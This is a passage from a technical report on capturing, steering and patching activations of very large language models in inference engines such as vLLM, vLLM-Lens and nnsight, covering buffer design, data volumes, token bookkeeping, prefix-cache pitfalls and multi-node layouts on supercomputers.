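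The same operation writes the current step number into a second buffer, and the system compares it with the expected number to detect captures that silently failed to run. In a test on 384 requests, Zhang and colleagues removed the capture after startup, and the system detected the failure every time. They also had to change the key under which vLLM stores compiled models, because vLLM could otherwise load a version from an earlier session that lacked the copy operation.

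Static buffers do the same job for edits. The vector $v$ and a switch $m_t$ for each token in the batch sit at fixed addresses, and the graph contains the operation

$$h'_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,v$$

Between passes, the CPU changes the contents of the buffers but not their addresses. Setting the switch $m_t$ to 1 steers a token and setting it to 0 leaves it unchanged, so one recording serves steered and unsteered requests in the same batch. The model's activations can also set the switch. In one example from Blum and colleagues, an operation at layer 12 tests whether the activation points in a certain direction and writes the result to a buffer. Layers 15 to 23 read the buffer, without going through the CPU, and add a vector only if the test succeeded. On a split model, every rank needs the same buffer contents.

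Blum and colleagues ran nine such applications on four models and lost 1.84% of throughput on average. One of the models was Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, split over two GPUs by tensor parallelism. The largest was Mistral Large, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, which ran on eight GPUs. No test used more than one node.

The system also recovers some of the attention weights that fused kernels discard. As the kernel works through the prompt, the total it divides by only grows, so a token's provisional weight can only fall. The modified kernel keeps every token whose provisional weight is above a threshold $\tau$, then removes those whose final weight is below it. Since the weights sum to one, at most $1/\tau$ tokens can remain, or 20 for a threshold of 0.05, however long the prompt is. A fixed-size buffer is therefore usually enough, and the kernel sets a flag if the buffer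 overflows. On 16,000-token inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised the time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores. The method suits experiments on strongly attended tokens but can't supply a full attention pattern.

### The volume of a full residual capture

A capture that doesn't stop the GPU can still produce more data than the server can move. For one vector per layer at two bytes per number, each token takes

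$$61 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 = 0.87 \text{ MB} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 126 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 = 4.1 \text{ MB}$$

for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B respectively. A single user's response at 50 tokens a second produces only 0.2 GB/s with Llama. A busy engine, or one reading long prompts, is far more demanding:

| Capturing every layer | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| One 4,000-token prompt | 3.5 GB | 16.5 GB |
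| 10,000 tokens per second | 8.7 GB/s | 41 GB/s |
| Largest pipeline stage at that speed | 3.0 GB/s (21 layers) | 20.6 GB/s (63 layers) |
| One hour at that speed | 31 TB | 149 TB |

The data moves from a GPU to the server's CPU memory over the GPU's PCIe link. On an H100, this link has a theoretical limit of about 64 GB/s in each direction, and real transfers are slower. One link could barely carry the full Llama capture, even if nothing else used it.

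Pipeline parallelism divides the load because each stage has only its own layers. With Llama on two nodes, each node must export 20.6 GB/s. If each of the node's eight ranks sends a different eighth of the tokens, each link carries 2.6 GB/s. If every rank instead sends its whole copy of the stream, the node's CPU memory receives 165 GB/s, and seven eighths of that is duplicate data.

Storage, shown in the last row of the table, is usually the tighter limit. Few research groups can store 149 TB for an hour of activations, so most captures have to select layers or tokens, or reduce the data on the GPU. One layer of Llama at 10,000 tokens a second produces only 0.33 GB/s.

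### vLLM's native extraction

vLLM's own feature for saving hidden states (its term for the residual stream between layers) began as a tool for speculative decoding methods such as EAGLE-3, in which the large model checks the tokens that a small draft model proposes. Training a draft model of this kind takes a great many hidden states. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes how the feature reuses existing parts of the engine:

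1. vLLM sets up a dummy draft model and sends it the hidden states of the layers that the user has chosen.
2. The dummy model has an attention layer that computes no attention. It writes the hidden states into its own KV cache, where keys and values would normally go.
3. A KV connector, a component that vLLM normally uses to move cached keys and values between machines, saves the hidden states to disk or sends them elsewhere.

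Like a cached key, a hidden state belongs to one token and depends on the tokens before it, so vLLM can manage the memory with its existing code. It doesn't free a block until the transfer has finished. The user gets a file with the token IDs and an array of hidden states. For 8,192 tokens and four layers of Qwen3-8B, the array takes 268 MB.

However, the hidden states take up memory that the real KV cache could use. DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache needs about 70 KB per token over all layers. Hidden states from all 61 layers need 874 KB, more than 12 times as much, so a full capture would leave room for far fewer requests. Capturing four layers takes 57 KB per token.

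The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction feature saved hidden states only for prompt tokens, stopped to write them to disk, and worked with tensor and data parallelism on a single node. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* for version 0.22 lists background threads for writing but still no option for generated tokens, which a later edition adds. The feature only reads activations, and only between layers. In ProjectDMX's comparison on Qwen3-4B, it captured 37 tensors per request, while ProjectDMX's own tool captured about 13 times as much data per token.

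Extraction is also no longer limited to a single node. vLLM's *Multi-Node Training* describes a version that streams hidden states over the network, for models such as Kimi-K3 that need two nodes. PyTorch's *TorchSpec* is the clearest evidence that this kind of extraction works on a very large mixture-of-experts model. It streams hidden states from vLLM or SGLang straight into the memory of separate training GPUs, without writing them to disk.

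PyTorch's example is Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters and the same width as DeepSeek-V3. The project trained a draft model on 6 billion tokens using four hidden states per token. Saving those states to disk would have needed about 344 TB. The project used H200 GPUs, where Kimi K2.5 fits on one node, but PyTorch also supplies a script that splits the model over 16 H100s on two nodes. The result shows that the data path can handle this volume, but it provides less evidence that the captured states are accurate, since a draft model can probably tolerate small errors that would matter in a patching experiment.

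### DMI-Lib

DMI-Lib, the tool behind ProjectDMX's comparison, can capture a tensor anywhere in the PyTorch code. It separates the copy on the GPU, which has to be fast, from work that can happen later. Yu and colleagues insert a small module at each point of interest, and the module's copy operation becomes part of the CUDA graph. This operation writes the activations into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory in which writing returns to the start after reaching the end.

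After each copy, the GPU writes a short record of the data's position and length. A CPU thread watches for these records, moves the data to pinned memory in batches, and matches it with a separate list of requests and token positions. Other threads rebuild the tensors and store them in a database. Meanwhile, the GPU can continue with the next layer.

In offline tests with seven capture points per layer, the tool slowed three dense models by 0.4–6.8%, while ordinary PyTorch hooks slowed them by 34–60%. These tests ran in Hugging Face's library, which generates text more slowly than vLLM and so probably sends less data per second over the link. In vLLM, with one hidden state per layer, the time per generated token rose by less than 10% at up to 16 requests a second.

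The ring buffer can absorb a burst, but it can't make up for a link that is too slow. If activations arrive at a rate $p$ and leave at a rate $d$, a buffer of size $R$ fills up after

$$\frac{R}{p-d} \text{ seconds}$$

A 2 GB buffer fills in an eighth of a second when data enters at 41 GB/s and leaves at 25 GB/s. The tool then either makes the model wait or stops recording some of the requests. Yu and colleagues overloaded the buffer with 325 capture points, including full attention patterns, on a workload of prompts only. Processing took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. In a related test, leaving some requests unrecorded reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%. The model still answered those requests, but a dataset collected this way is no longer a random sample. One built-in rule drops the newest requests first, so which requests go unrecorded depends on the load.

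When a model runs on several GPUs, each rank has its own ring buffer and labels its records with its place in the layout. The ranks don't communicate about the capture, so the slices have to be joined afterwards. Yu and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.7–3.3% for Qwen3-14B with tensor parallelism on up to four GPUs. They say the design also covers pipeline and expert parallelism, but they report no test on a mixture-of-experts model or on several nodes.

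Expert parallelism may need more than extra labels. The CPU prepares its list of requests and token positions before each pass begins, which works for the residual stream because the tokens reaching each capture point are already known. After dispatch, the tokens reaching a capture point aren't known until the router has run. The tool would also need the engine's own index tables.

### vLLM Hook

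IBM's vLLM Hook can edit activations as well as capture them, and its two versions work so differently that measurements of one are a poor guide to the other. The original version used PyTorch hooks. Ko and Chen (2026) report in *vLLM.hook* that running Granite 3.1 8B took 1.072 seconds with attention data capture and 1.060 seconds without it. Running the small model Phi-3-mini took 2.71 seconds with steering and 2.67 seconds without it.

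Yu and colleagues found the same version unusable for serving. Even at one request a second, the first token took 10–15 times as long to arrive, and later tokens took 5–8 times as long. The workloads explain much of the difference. Ko and Chen's example needed data from selected attention heads, while Yu and colleagues copied the hidden states of every layer to the CPU, and the model had to wait for each copy. The loss of CUDA graphs added to the delay. Ko and Chen don't say in their slides whether their runs without hooks used CUDA graphs. If those runs didn't, the comparison leaves out that part of the slowdown.

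Version 1, which Ko and colleagues released in November 2026, builds capture and steering into the CUDA graphs. It adds its code to vLLM's GPU workers and reserves a static buffer for each captured layer. It maps tokens to requests before each pass and empties the buffers afterwards. It includes workers for hidden states, queries and keys, and steering, and users can set the layers or steering strength for each request. PyTorch hooks are still available for other values, but only in eager mode.

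Ko and colleagues describe the overhead of version 1 as small but give no figures. Its code looks up how tensor parallelism has split the heads, so the tool can probably run on several GPUs. They report no test on a mixture-of-experts model or on more than one node, so a team that wants to use it on DeepSeek-V3 would have to test whether it works there.

### Missing, extra and misplaced tokens

A working capture can still have the wrong rows, because an engine doesn't process every request from first token to last in one pass. When a prompt starts with the same tokens as an earlier one, vLLM's prefix caching reuses the keys and values for those tokens. If 3,200 of 4,000 prompt tokens come from the cache, the model computes only the other 800. A hook then gets 800 rows, the first of which belongs to token 3,200 (counting from 0). vLLM always computes the last prompt token, so Zhang and colleagues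 read only that token's activations. Native extraction avoids the missing rows in principle, because it caches the hidden states too.

Engines also split long prompts into chunks. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per pass, the 4,000-token prompt takes at least two passes, and a buffer that keeps only the latest pass would lose the first chunk's activations. A hook that edits "the last token" in every pass would also edit token 2,047, in the middle of the prompt. Schmitt-Ulms lists support for chunked prompts as a benefit of native extraction's design, but according to vLLM's later documentation, native extraction is incompatible with chunking and users have to turn chunking off.

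Speculative decoding processes some tokens that never become part of the response. If a draft model proposes three tokens, the large model processes four together: the latest accepted token and the three proposals. If it accepts the first proposal and rejects the second, the capture has to discard the last two rows of activations after the check. Replay also adds meaningless rows, because vLLM pads a batch to the next recorded size.

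When a response finishes, the engine also reassigns its batch row to another request. Zhang and colleagues tested a monitor that stored its data by row instead of by request and didn't clear it when a new request took over the row. This changed 904 of the monitor's 1,704 decisions and released 878 responses that it would otherwise have blocked. Every saved vector therefore needs a request ID and a token position. For edits, a log of where each one took effect serves the same purpose. *VERS* (2026), a steering method that runs inside vLLM, includes audits that confirm its edits reached the intended tokens.

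### Edited values left in the KV cache

Prefix caching can also carry an edit from one experiment into the next. If a researcher adds $v$ after layer 20 of Llama 3.1 405B, layers 21 to 126 compute their keys and values from the edited residual stream. vLLM stores these under the text of the prompt, with no record of the edit. If the researcher then sends the same prompt without steering, vLLM reuses them and recomputes only the last few tokens, which attend to keys and values from the steered run.

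Running the unedited prompt first also causes errors, because the steered run then reuses the clean keys and values, and the edit reaches only the tokens that vLLM recomputes. In either order, the two conditions become more alike, so the experiment would usually underestimate the effect of steering. Activation patching is especially vulnerable to this problem. A typical study runs the same prompt hundreds of times with the patch at a different layer each time, so a patch at layer 40 could reuse keys and values changed by an earlier patch at layer 20.

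Blum and colleagues' system doesn't support different edits for requests that share a cached prefix, which they list as a limitation. The safest solution is to turn prefix caching off and recompute every prompt. vLLM also accepts a "salt" with each request, a string that keeps one user's cache apart from another's. Using a separate salt for each edit would keep the caches for different edits apart in the same way. An edit at layer 20 would leave the keys and values of layers 1 to 20 valid, but vLLM can't reuse those layers alone because its cache blocks span all layers.

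## Sending one experiment to many worker processes

In a notebook, an edit is a few lines of Python that run in the same process as the model, but an inference engine splits the work over many processes. On three nodes of H100s, DeepSeek-V3 at 16-bit precision runs in 24 worker processes, and a separate scheduler decides which tokens they handle in each pass. The researcher's program runs in another process, often on another machine, so it has no model object to attach a hook to. Other software has to send the edit to the workers, apply it to the right tokens and return the captured values.

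### From the client to the workers and back

vLLM-Lens is a vLLM plug-in that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released in April 2026. A researcher sends vLLM an ordinary request with some extra fields. One field lists the layers whose residual stream the researcher wants. Another holds steering vectors, each with its layers, its strength and the token positions to change. The documentation of vLLM-Lens describes what happens next:

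1. The plug-in intercepts the request, reads the extra fields, sets up hooks on the workers if they aren't there yet, and sends the steering vectors straight to the workers.
2. In every pass, the hooks look up which rows of the batch belong to the request, and edit or copy only those rows.
3. The workers move captured activations to CPU memory, compress them without loss and keep them until the request finishes.
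4. The plug-in intercepts the finished response, collects the activations from the workers and returns them with the text.

The second step is the hardest. As Blum and colleagues explain, engines put together a new batch for every pass and join the tokens of all its requests into one tensor, with one row per token. The tensor itself doesn't show where one request ends and the next begins. vLLM keeps that information in a list of boundaries and a list of request IDs, and vLLM-Lens reads both. Suppose a batch has ten rows and the boundaries are 0, 1, 6 and 10:

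| Request | What it is doing | Rows | Positions in its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Generating, after 300 earlier tokens | 0 | 300 |
| B | Starting a five-token prompt | 1–5 | 0–4 |
| C | Continuing a long prompt, after 2,048 tokens | 6–9 | 2,048–2,051 |

To steer only request C, a hook adds $v$ to rows 6 to 9. To steer a single token of C, it also has to convert rows into positions. If a request's first row is $q$ and the engine has already processed $n$ of its tokens, row $j$ holds position $n + (j - q)$. Row 8 therefore holds position $2{,}048 + (8 - 6) = 2{,}050$. In the next pass, request B may have one row instead of five and C may start at a different row, so the hook has to repeat the lookup each pass. With pipeline parallelism, different stages can process different batches at once, so each worker needs the boundaries of its own batch.

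The plug-in steers on every tensor-parallel rank but captures on only one rank per group, because the ranks in a group hold identical copies of the residual stream. With four pipeline stages of four ranks each, capturing every layer involves four of the 16 workers, and each returns activations for a quarter of the layers.

Some captured rows have no matching token in the response, because vLLM's scheduler often runs a little past the point where a response stops. vLLM discards the extra tokens, and the plug-in discards their activations. If the client is on another machine, the activations travel as base64, a text encoding that makes data a third larger. Activations from one layer of DeepSeek-V3 for 4,000 tokens grow from 57 MB to 76 MB, before any compression. Steering vectors are much smaller. One for Llama 3.1 405B takes 33 KB at two bytes per number, so sending it to every worker adds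 almost no overhead.

This method depends on parts of vLLM that can change without notice. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* rewrites the code that prepares and runs each batch, and moves much of the bookkeeping from the CPU to the GPU. The rewrite leaves vLLM's public interface unchanged, but it could break a plug-in that reads internal lists of boundaries. A team that relies on such a plug-in should pin its vLLM version and retest row selection after each upgrade.

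### Running the researcher's own code

vLLM-Lens sends the workers data, such as layer numbers and vectors. nnsight sends them a program. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a `with` block, as if the activations were already there, and nnsight runs that code alongside the model's forward pass.

The first published design turned the code into an intervention graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded each operation in the block without running it, then stored the graph as JSON, a plain text format, so that any machine with the model could load and run it. "Getters" connect the graph to values it reads from the model, and "setters" connect it to the places where it writes. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an edit can't depend on a value the model computes later. This is why an edit at layer 20 that depends on layer 100 has to wait for a second pass.

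Newer versions run the code itself. According to nnsight's guide, the library extracts the text of the block, compiles it into a function and starts the function in a separate thread. Suppose the code reads the output of layer 20:

1. The thread reaches that line and waits.
2. The model runs until layer 20 finishes, and a PyTorch hook passes the output to the thread.
3. The model now waits while the thread works with the real tensor and, if the researcher wants an edit, puts a new value in its place.
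4. When the thread needs another value or has finished, the model continues.

A researcher can put several prompts in one batch and give each its own block of code. Each block gets only its own prompt's rows, so the index −1 still means that prompt's last token. The blocks run one at a time, so two edits can't change the same tensor at once.

On a tensor-parallel model, nnsight (Fiotto-Kaufman et al.) gathers the slices of a split tensor, passes the full tensor to the researcher's code and splits the result again, much as FlexModel does. But FlexModel runs the researcher's function on one rank, while nnsight sends the whole experiment to every rank, and each rank runs it. Edits that add random noise therefore need the same seed on every rank.

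### NDIF, a shared service

Since an experiment in this form is separate from the model, someone else can host the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, keeps large models loaded and runs nnsight experiments on them for many researchers. The researcher's computer loads the model's structure but not its weights. Adding `remote=True` to the code sends the experiment to NDIF.

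For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, NDIF uses tensor parallelism. A router sends the request to the first rank, which passes it to all the others. Each rank runs the experiment with its own slice of the weights. The first rank then gathers the results and puts them in a store, and the researcher's computer downloads them from there.

NDIF returns only the values that the code explicitly saves, which can greatly reduce traffic. The residual stream of all 126 Llama layers for a 4,000-token prompt is 16.5 GB, which would take over four and a half minutes to send at 60 MB/s. If the experiment only needs the difference between two words' scores, NDIF can compute it on the server and return a single number. nnsight can also bundle several passes into one request, so an activation recorded in the first pass can be used in the third without leaving the server, and the researcher waits in the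 queue only once.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published three timing comparisons, each using activation patching on 32 sentences in which the model must identify which person received something.

The first ran nnsight and three other research libraries on a node with four H100s. On Llama 3.1 8B, patching took 0.335 seconds with nnsight and between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds with the others. This shows that nnsight adds little overhead compared with ordinary PyTorch hooks. All four libraries ran the models in plain PyTorch, so the timings don't measure the overhead inside a fast engine.

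The second test compared loading a model on the researcher's own node with using one that NDIF had already loaded. It used Meta's older OPT models, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the researcher's node grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF's set-up time was negligible. NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay, and remote runs were faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. A team that loads a model once on its own node and runs experiments all day would avoid NDIF's queue, and would gain much less from NDIF than these results suggest.

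The third test compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. Petals sends the residual stream to the researcher's machine for editing and then back into the model. Both systems ran on a single GPU, over a link of about 60 MB/s. They were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching because the activations stayed on the server.

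None of these comparisons timed a model that needs more than one node. NDIF hosted Llama 3.1 405B for a group of early testers, so the approach works at that size. The paper does not measure its speed at that size or the overhead of gathering split values.

### What nnsight supports now

nnsight has changed a good deal since then. nnsight's release notes for version 0.5.13, from December 2025, describe rebuilt support for vLLM that includes tensor parallelism. Version 0.8.4, from November 2026, has wrappers for vLLM and for Hugging Face's libraries, and can also wrap any other PyTorch model. nnsight's overview of that version mentions neither pipeline nor expert parallelism. In April 2026, the developers of vLLM-Lens wrote that nnsight's vLLM version lacked pipeline parallelism. It may have gained it since, but a team should test this before planning around it.

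Without pipeline parallelism, Llama 3.1 405B can't use its usual two-node layout, and all 16 ranks have to form one tensor-parallel group. DeepSeek-V3's 128 attention heads don't divide evenly over the 24 GPUs of three nodes, so at 16-bit precision a purely tensor-parallel layout would take four nodes, with four heads on each of 32 ranks.

Using 8-bit weights avoids this, since DeepSeek-V3 then fits on one node of eight H200s. There, nnsight can use vLLM with tensor parallelism or Hugging Face's option to spread whole layers over the GPUs from a single process. The second option keeps each layer whole, so the code never has to handle slices or partial sums, and an edit written for a small model should work with few changes. However, usually only one of the eight GPUs is running at a time. For a few hundred short prompts, this may still be the fastest way to get a correct result.

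### Benchmarks of vLLM-Lens

vLLM-Lens does support pipeline parallelism, and its developers say it supports tensor, data and expert parallelism as well. They tested its speed in two benchmarks.

The first test used OPT-30B on one GPU. Each tool generated 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset and captured the residual stream at one layer for every token. For tools without automatic batching, the developers started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the batch size until the run fit in memory.

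| Alternative | How many times faster vLLM-Lens was |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 |
| nnsight 0.6.3 with vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than vLLM without any capture. Much of its advantage over Hugging Face Transformers and TransformerLens therefore probably comes from vLLM itself, which the developers say is about ten times as fast as Hugging Face's library. The comparison with nnsight is more informative because both tools used vLLM.

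The benchmark also went out of date quickly. The vLLM-Lens developers attributed most of nnsight's slowness to problems that a version then in development was meant to fix. In a provisional test, that version matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four GPUs with tensor parallelism. The developers acknowledge that they may have favoured vLLM-Lens by tuning it on the same cluster they used for the benchmark, but they expect it to have a larger advantage when requests in one batch need different operations, such as steering for some and probes for others.

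In the second benchmark, vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from a dataset of role-play conversations. Each node had four H100s.

| Model | Parameters | Nodes | Layout | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 2 tensor-parallel ranks | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 4 tensor-parallel ranks | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 4 stages of 4 ranks | 3:22 |
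| GLM 5 (8-bit) | 745 billion | 5 | 5 stages of 4 ranks | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4 stages of 4 ranks | 4:26 |

The DeepSeek V3.2 experiment used 16 GPUs for 3 minutes 22 seconds, or about 0.9 GPU-hours. That is little enough compute for a researcher to repeat a probe experiment many times in a day. The result is also good evidence that existing software can capture the residual stream of very large mixture-of-experts models across several nodes.

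The benchmark gives less information about overhead. It doesn't include a run of plain vLLM on the same layouts, so we don't know how much time capture adds at this size. It also doesn't include a comparison with another tool, because nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory on multi-node setups with more than 100 samples, even with small models. The benchmark measures only time, so checking the captured values would require a separate test that compares them with those from a trusted run.

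At its April 2026 release, vLLM-Lens worked only with the residual stream. It could steer DeepSeek V3.2 but couldn't read a router score, replace an attention head's output or switch off an expert. Users can add hooks by editing the source code, which the developers say coding agents do fairly easily. Each new hook has to handle slices, partial sums and expert routing, and the existing code is little help because the residual stream is the simplest case.

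### Flexible code and fixed operations

A short list of operations may not be very restrictive. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods for monitoring or steering models and found that eight hook locations in a layer were enough for all of them. The methods read a value, write one, or write one only if a condition holds. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) also uses a fixed list, with a configuration file that names the internal states to capture or change.

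But the survey covered methods that someone might run in a deployed product, and exploratory research is less predictable. A researcher may want to apply the final layer's word-scoring step to a middle layer, skip a layer, or compute gradients (how strongly a small change to each activation affects the output). nnsight can do all of these in ordinary PyTorch. Researchers can do less when the model runs in vLLM, because inference engines generally don't keep the data needed for gradients and user code still can't reach a value inside a fused kernel.

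| | nnsight with vLLM | vLLM-Lens | Blum and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher supplies | Python code | Layers, positions and vectors | Operations compiled before serving begins |
| What it can access | Inputs and outputs of modules | Residual stream | Eight locations per layer, including router scores |
| Largest layout in published tests | Four GPUs | Five nodes | Eight GPUs on one node |

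Debugging is harder with user code, because an error occurs in a thread or process far from the line that caused it. nnsight rebuilds its error messages to point to the researcher's line, and can check tensor shapes before running the model. But code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 can still wait forever, since layer 2 has already run. If a loop over generated tokens has no fixed end, nnsight skips all the code after it and gives only a warning. On a split model, one stuck rank can also leave the others waiting at the next all-reduce. vLLM-Lens's developers, who have a competing tool, found nnsight's approach difficult to debug.

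A fixed list allows more checking in advance. Blum and colleagues' compiler rejects an operation that lacks an argument or refers to a location the model doesn't have. It also rejects a conditional edit unless the condition comes from an earlier layer. These checks can't detect a badly chosen vector or the wrong layer.

Fixed operations can also be faster because the engine can build them into its CUDA graphs, while user code makes the GPU wait for Python each time the code reads a value. vLLM-Lens falls between the two approaches because it offers fixed operations but applies them with PyTorch hooks.

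On a shared machine, security may determine whether users can send arbitrary code or only an intervention graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast NDIF with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Such code could interfere with other users' work, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. For DeepSeek-V3 at 16-bit precision, each user would need three nodes of eight GPUs. NDIF's users could share one model because an intervention graph contained only known tensor operations and users got copies of the parameters instead of the originals.

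That argument is weaker for newer versions of nnsight, which run the researcher's Python directly. Even `print` statements in a remote experiment run on the server and return their output as log messages. A host can still isolate the code in a restricted process, but safety then depends on the isolation rather than on the form of the experiment. The difference hardly matters for a team with its own cluster, where everyone can already run code on the nodes.

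Even with fixed operations, the workers still have to unpack whatever the client sends, and pickle, Python's usual format for objects, can run code while unpacking. A shared server should leave off `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION`, a setting that vLLM's release notes for version 0.9.0 list under security. A harmless request can also be too large. Capturing all 61 layers of DeepSeek-V3 for one 4,000-token prompt puts 3.5 GB into the workers' CPU memory before compression, so 100 such requests at once could need 350 GB. A shared service also needs a limit on how much each user can capture.

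## Network traffic and model layout on a supercomputer

Researchers without their own H100 cluster can apply for time on a public supercomputer. Two of the largest are Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory, each with about 10,000 nodes. DeepSeek-V3 needs only a few of those nodes. But Frontier has AMD GPUs and Aurora has Intel GPUs, and both connect their nodes with Slingshot, a relatively slow network that the fastest expert-parallel software wasn't written for. A layout that works well on an NVIDIA cluster may therefore run slowly on these machines or not run at all.

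### Links inside a node and between nodes

A Frontier node has four AMD MI250X packages with two GPUs in each, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide*. Two GPUs in the same package can exchange data at 200 GB/s in each direction, and GPUs in different packages at 50–100 GB/s. Four 25 GB/s network cards connect the node to the Slingshot network, so the eight GPUs share 100 GB/s.

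Each Aurora node has six Intel GPUs and eight Slingshot network cards, and every GPU has a direct link to each of the other five (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Machine Overview*). The node's total network speed is 200 GB/s, or 25 GB/s per card (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Exascale Architecture*, 2025). *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025) gives 28 GB/s for each link between GPUs, only slightly more than one card. Moving data within the node is still faster because a GPU can use all five links at once.

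The last column below is an NVIDIA cluster that Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UEP*, rented to test expert-parallel software:

| | Frontier | Aurora | H100 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per node | 8 of 64 GB | 6 of 128 GB | 8 of 80 GB |
| GPU memory per node | 512 GB | 768 GB | 640 GB |
| One GPU to another in the node | 50–200 GB/s | 28 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Network per node | 100 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
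| Network share of one GPU | 12.5 GB/s | 33 GB/s | 50 GB/s |

These are peak speeds in one direction, and real transfers are slower.

### The fewest nodes that hold the model

At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take 1,342 GB. Dividing by the GPU memory of a Frontier node and an Aurora node gives

$$\frac{1{,}342}{512} = 2.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1{,}342}{768} = 1.7$$

so the weights fit on three Frontier nodes or two Aurora nodes.

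Three Frontier nodes leave little memory beyond what the weights use. An MoE layer takes about 23 GB. With a third of the layers on each node, the fullest nodes hold 20 MoE layers. These take 460 GB and leave about 6 GB free on each GPU. With tensor parallelism inside the node, every GPU keeps a full copy of the attention latents for its stage, so a KV cache for 100,000 tokens takes 2.3 GB per GPU. A buffer that captures the residual stream after each of the 20 layers for 8,192 tokens takes another 2.3 GB. Less than 2 GB remains for temporary results, communication buffers and the engine. A fourth node raises the free memory to about 20 GB per GPU before the cache and buffers, so four is a more realistic minimum.

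DeepSeek-V3's 128 attention heads don't divide evenly over the six GPUs in one Aurora node or the twelve in two. For uneven splits like this, vLLM's documentation recommends turning off tensor parallelism and giving each GPU its own pipeline stage. On two Aurora nodes, each of the twelve stages would hold at most five MoE layers, which would take up 115 GB of the GPU's 128 GB.

Llama 3.1 405B needs two nodes on either machine, but long prompts take more memory than they do with DeepSeek-V3. Its KV cache takes 516 KB per token, compared with 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). At 100,000 tokens, the cache for the whole model takes 52 GB for Llama and 7 GB for DeepSeek-V3.

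### Traffic per token

Pipeline parallelism sends the least data. A token's residual stream crosses each boundary between stages once, which takes $7{,}168 \times 2 = 14{,}336$ bytes. An engine that stores the stream as two tensors sends twice as much.

Suppose instead that all 32 GPUs of four Frontier nodes form one tensor-parallel group. Each of the 61 layers needs two all-reduces of a 14 KB vector. In a common method, the ranks form a ring, and each rank sends its neighbour almost twice the vector's size per all-reduce. For every token, the traffic from each node to the next is

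$$61 \times 2 \times \frac{2 \times 31}{32} \times 14{,}336 \approx 3.4 \text{ MB}$$

or more than 200 times as much as with pipeline parallelism.

Expert parallelism sends a token's vector to eight experts in each of the 58 MoE layers. DeepSeek uses one byte per number for dispatch and two for combine, so the total is at most

$$58 \times 8 \times 7{,}168 \times (1 + 2) \approx 10 \text{ MB}$$

Traffic between nodes is usually lower, because some of the chosen experts are on the token's own node and others share a node. Software can send one copy of the token's data to each node and distribute it over the faster links within the node. Each node then adds up its experts' weighted outputs and returns one vector. With four nodes, a token is sent to at most three others, which lowers the limit to 3.7 MB.

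| Layout over four nodes | Traffic between nodes, per token |
|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | 14 KB at each boundary |
| Tensor parallelism | 3.4 MB from each node to the next |
| Expert parallelism, one copy per expert | Up to 10 MB in total |
| Expert parallelism, one copy per node | Up to 3.7 MB in total |

For a 4,000-token prompt, sending the residual stream over one of Frontier's network cards takes 2.3 milliseconds. The tensor-parallel traffic would take 0.54 seconds over one card, or 0.14 seconds if the software used all four perfectly. During generation, the vectors are small, so delays matter more than volume. The 122 all-reduces must run one after another because each block needs the previous block's finished sum. If the network added 20 microseconds to each (an illustrative figure), every generated token would take 2.4 milliseconds longer. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor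 parallelism inside a node.

Expert parallelism also sends megabytes per token, but engineers often run it across nodes. Each rank sends only the tokens of its own requests, which spreads the traffic over all the network cards. The engine can also alternate between two half-batches, computing one while transferring data for the other.

Even so, the network limits the speed of expert parallelism. Zhao and colleagues calculated this limit for an ideal system with one expert per GPU, 32 tokens on each GPU and a 50 GB/s network card for each. Counting the shared expert as a ninth destination and rounding the width to 7,000, one dispatch and combine takes

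$$\frac{(1+2) \times 32 \times 9 \times 7{,}000}{50 \times 10^9} = 121 \text{ microseconds}$$

With two half-batches and 61 layers, the time per token comes to 14.8 milliseconds, or 67 tokens a second for each user. With Frontier's 12.5 GB/s per GPU, the same formula gives 59 milliseconds, or 17 tokens a second. Both are theoretical limits, but the gap suggests that a layout built for DeepSeek's cluster would run much more slowly on Frontier.

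### Layouts for serving and for capture

DeepSeek runs the model in two separate groups of machines, one for prompts and one for generation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the smallest unit of each:

| | Processing prompts | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 nodes, 32 GPUs | 40 nodes, 320 GPUs |
| Attention | 8 groups of 4 tensor-parallel ranks | 80 groups of 4 tensor-parallel ranks |
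| Experts | 8 per GPU, plus an extra copy of a busy one | 1 per GPU |
| Dispatch between nodes | To the node, then on to the GPU | Straight to the expert's GPU |

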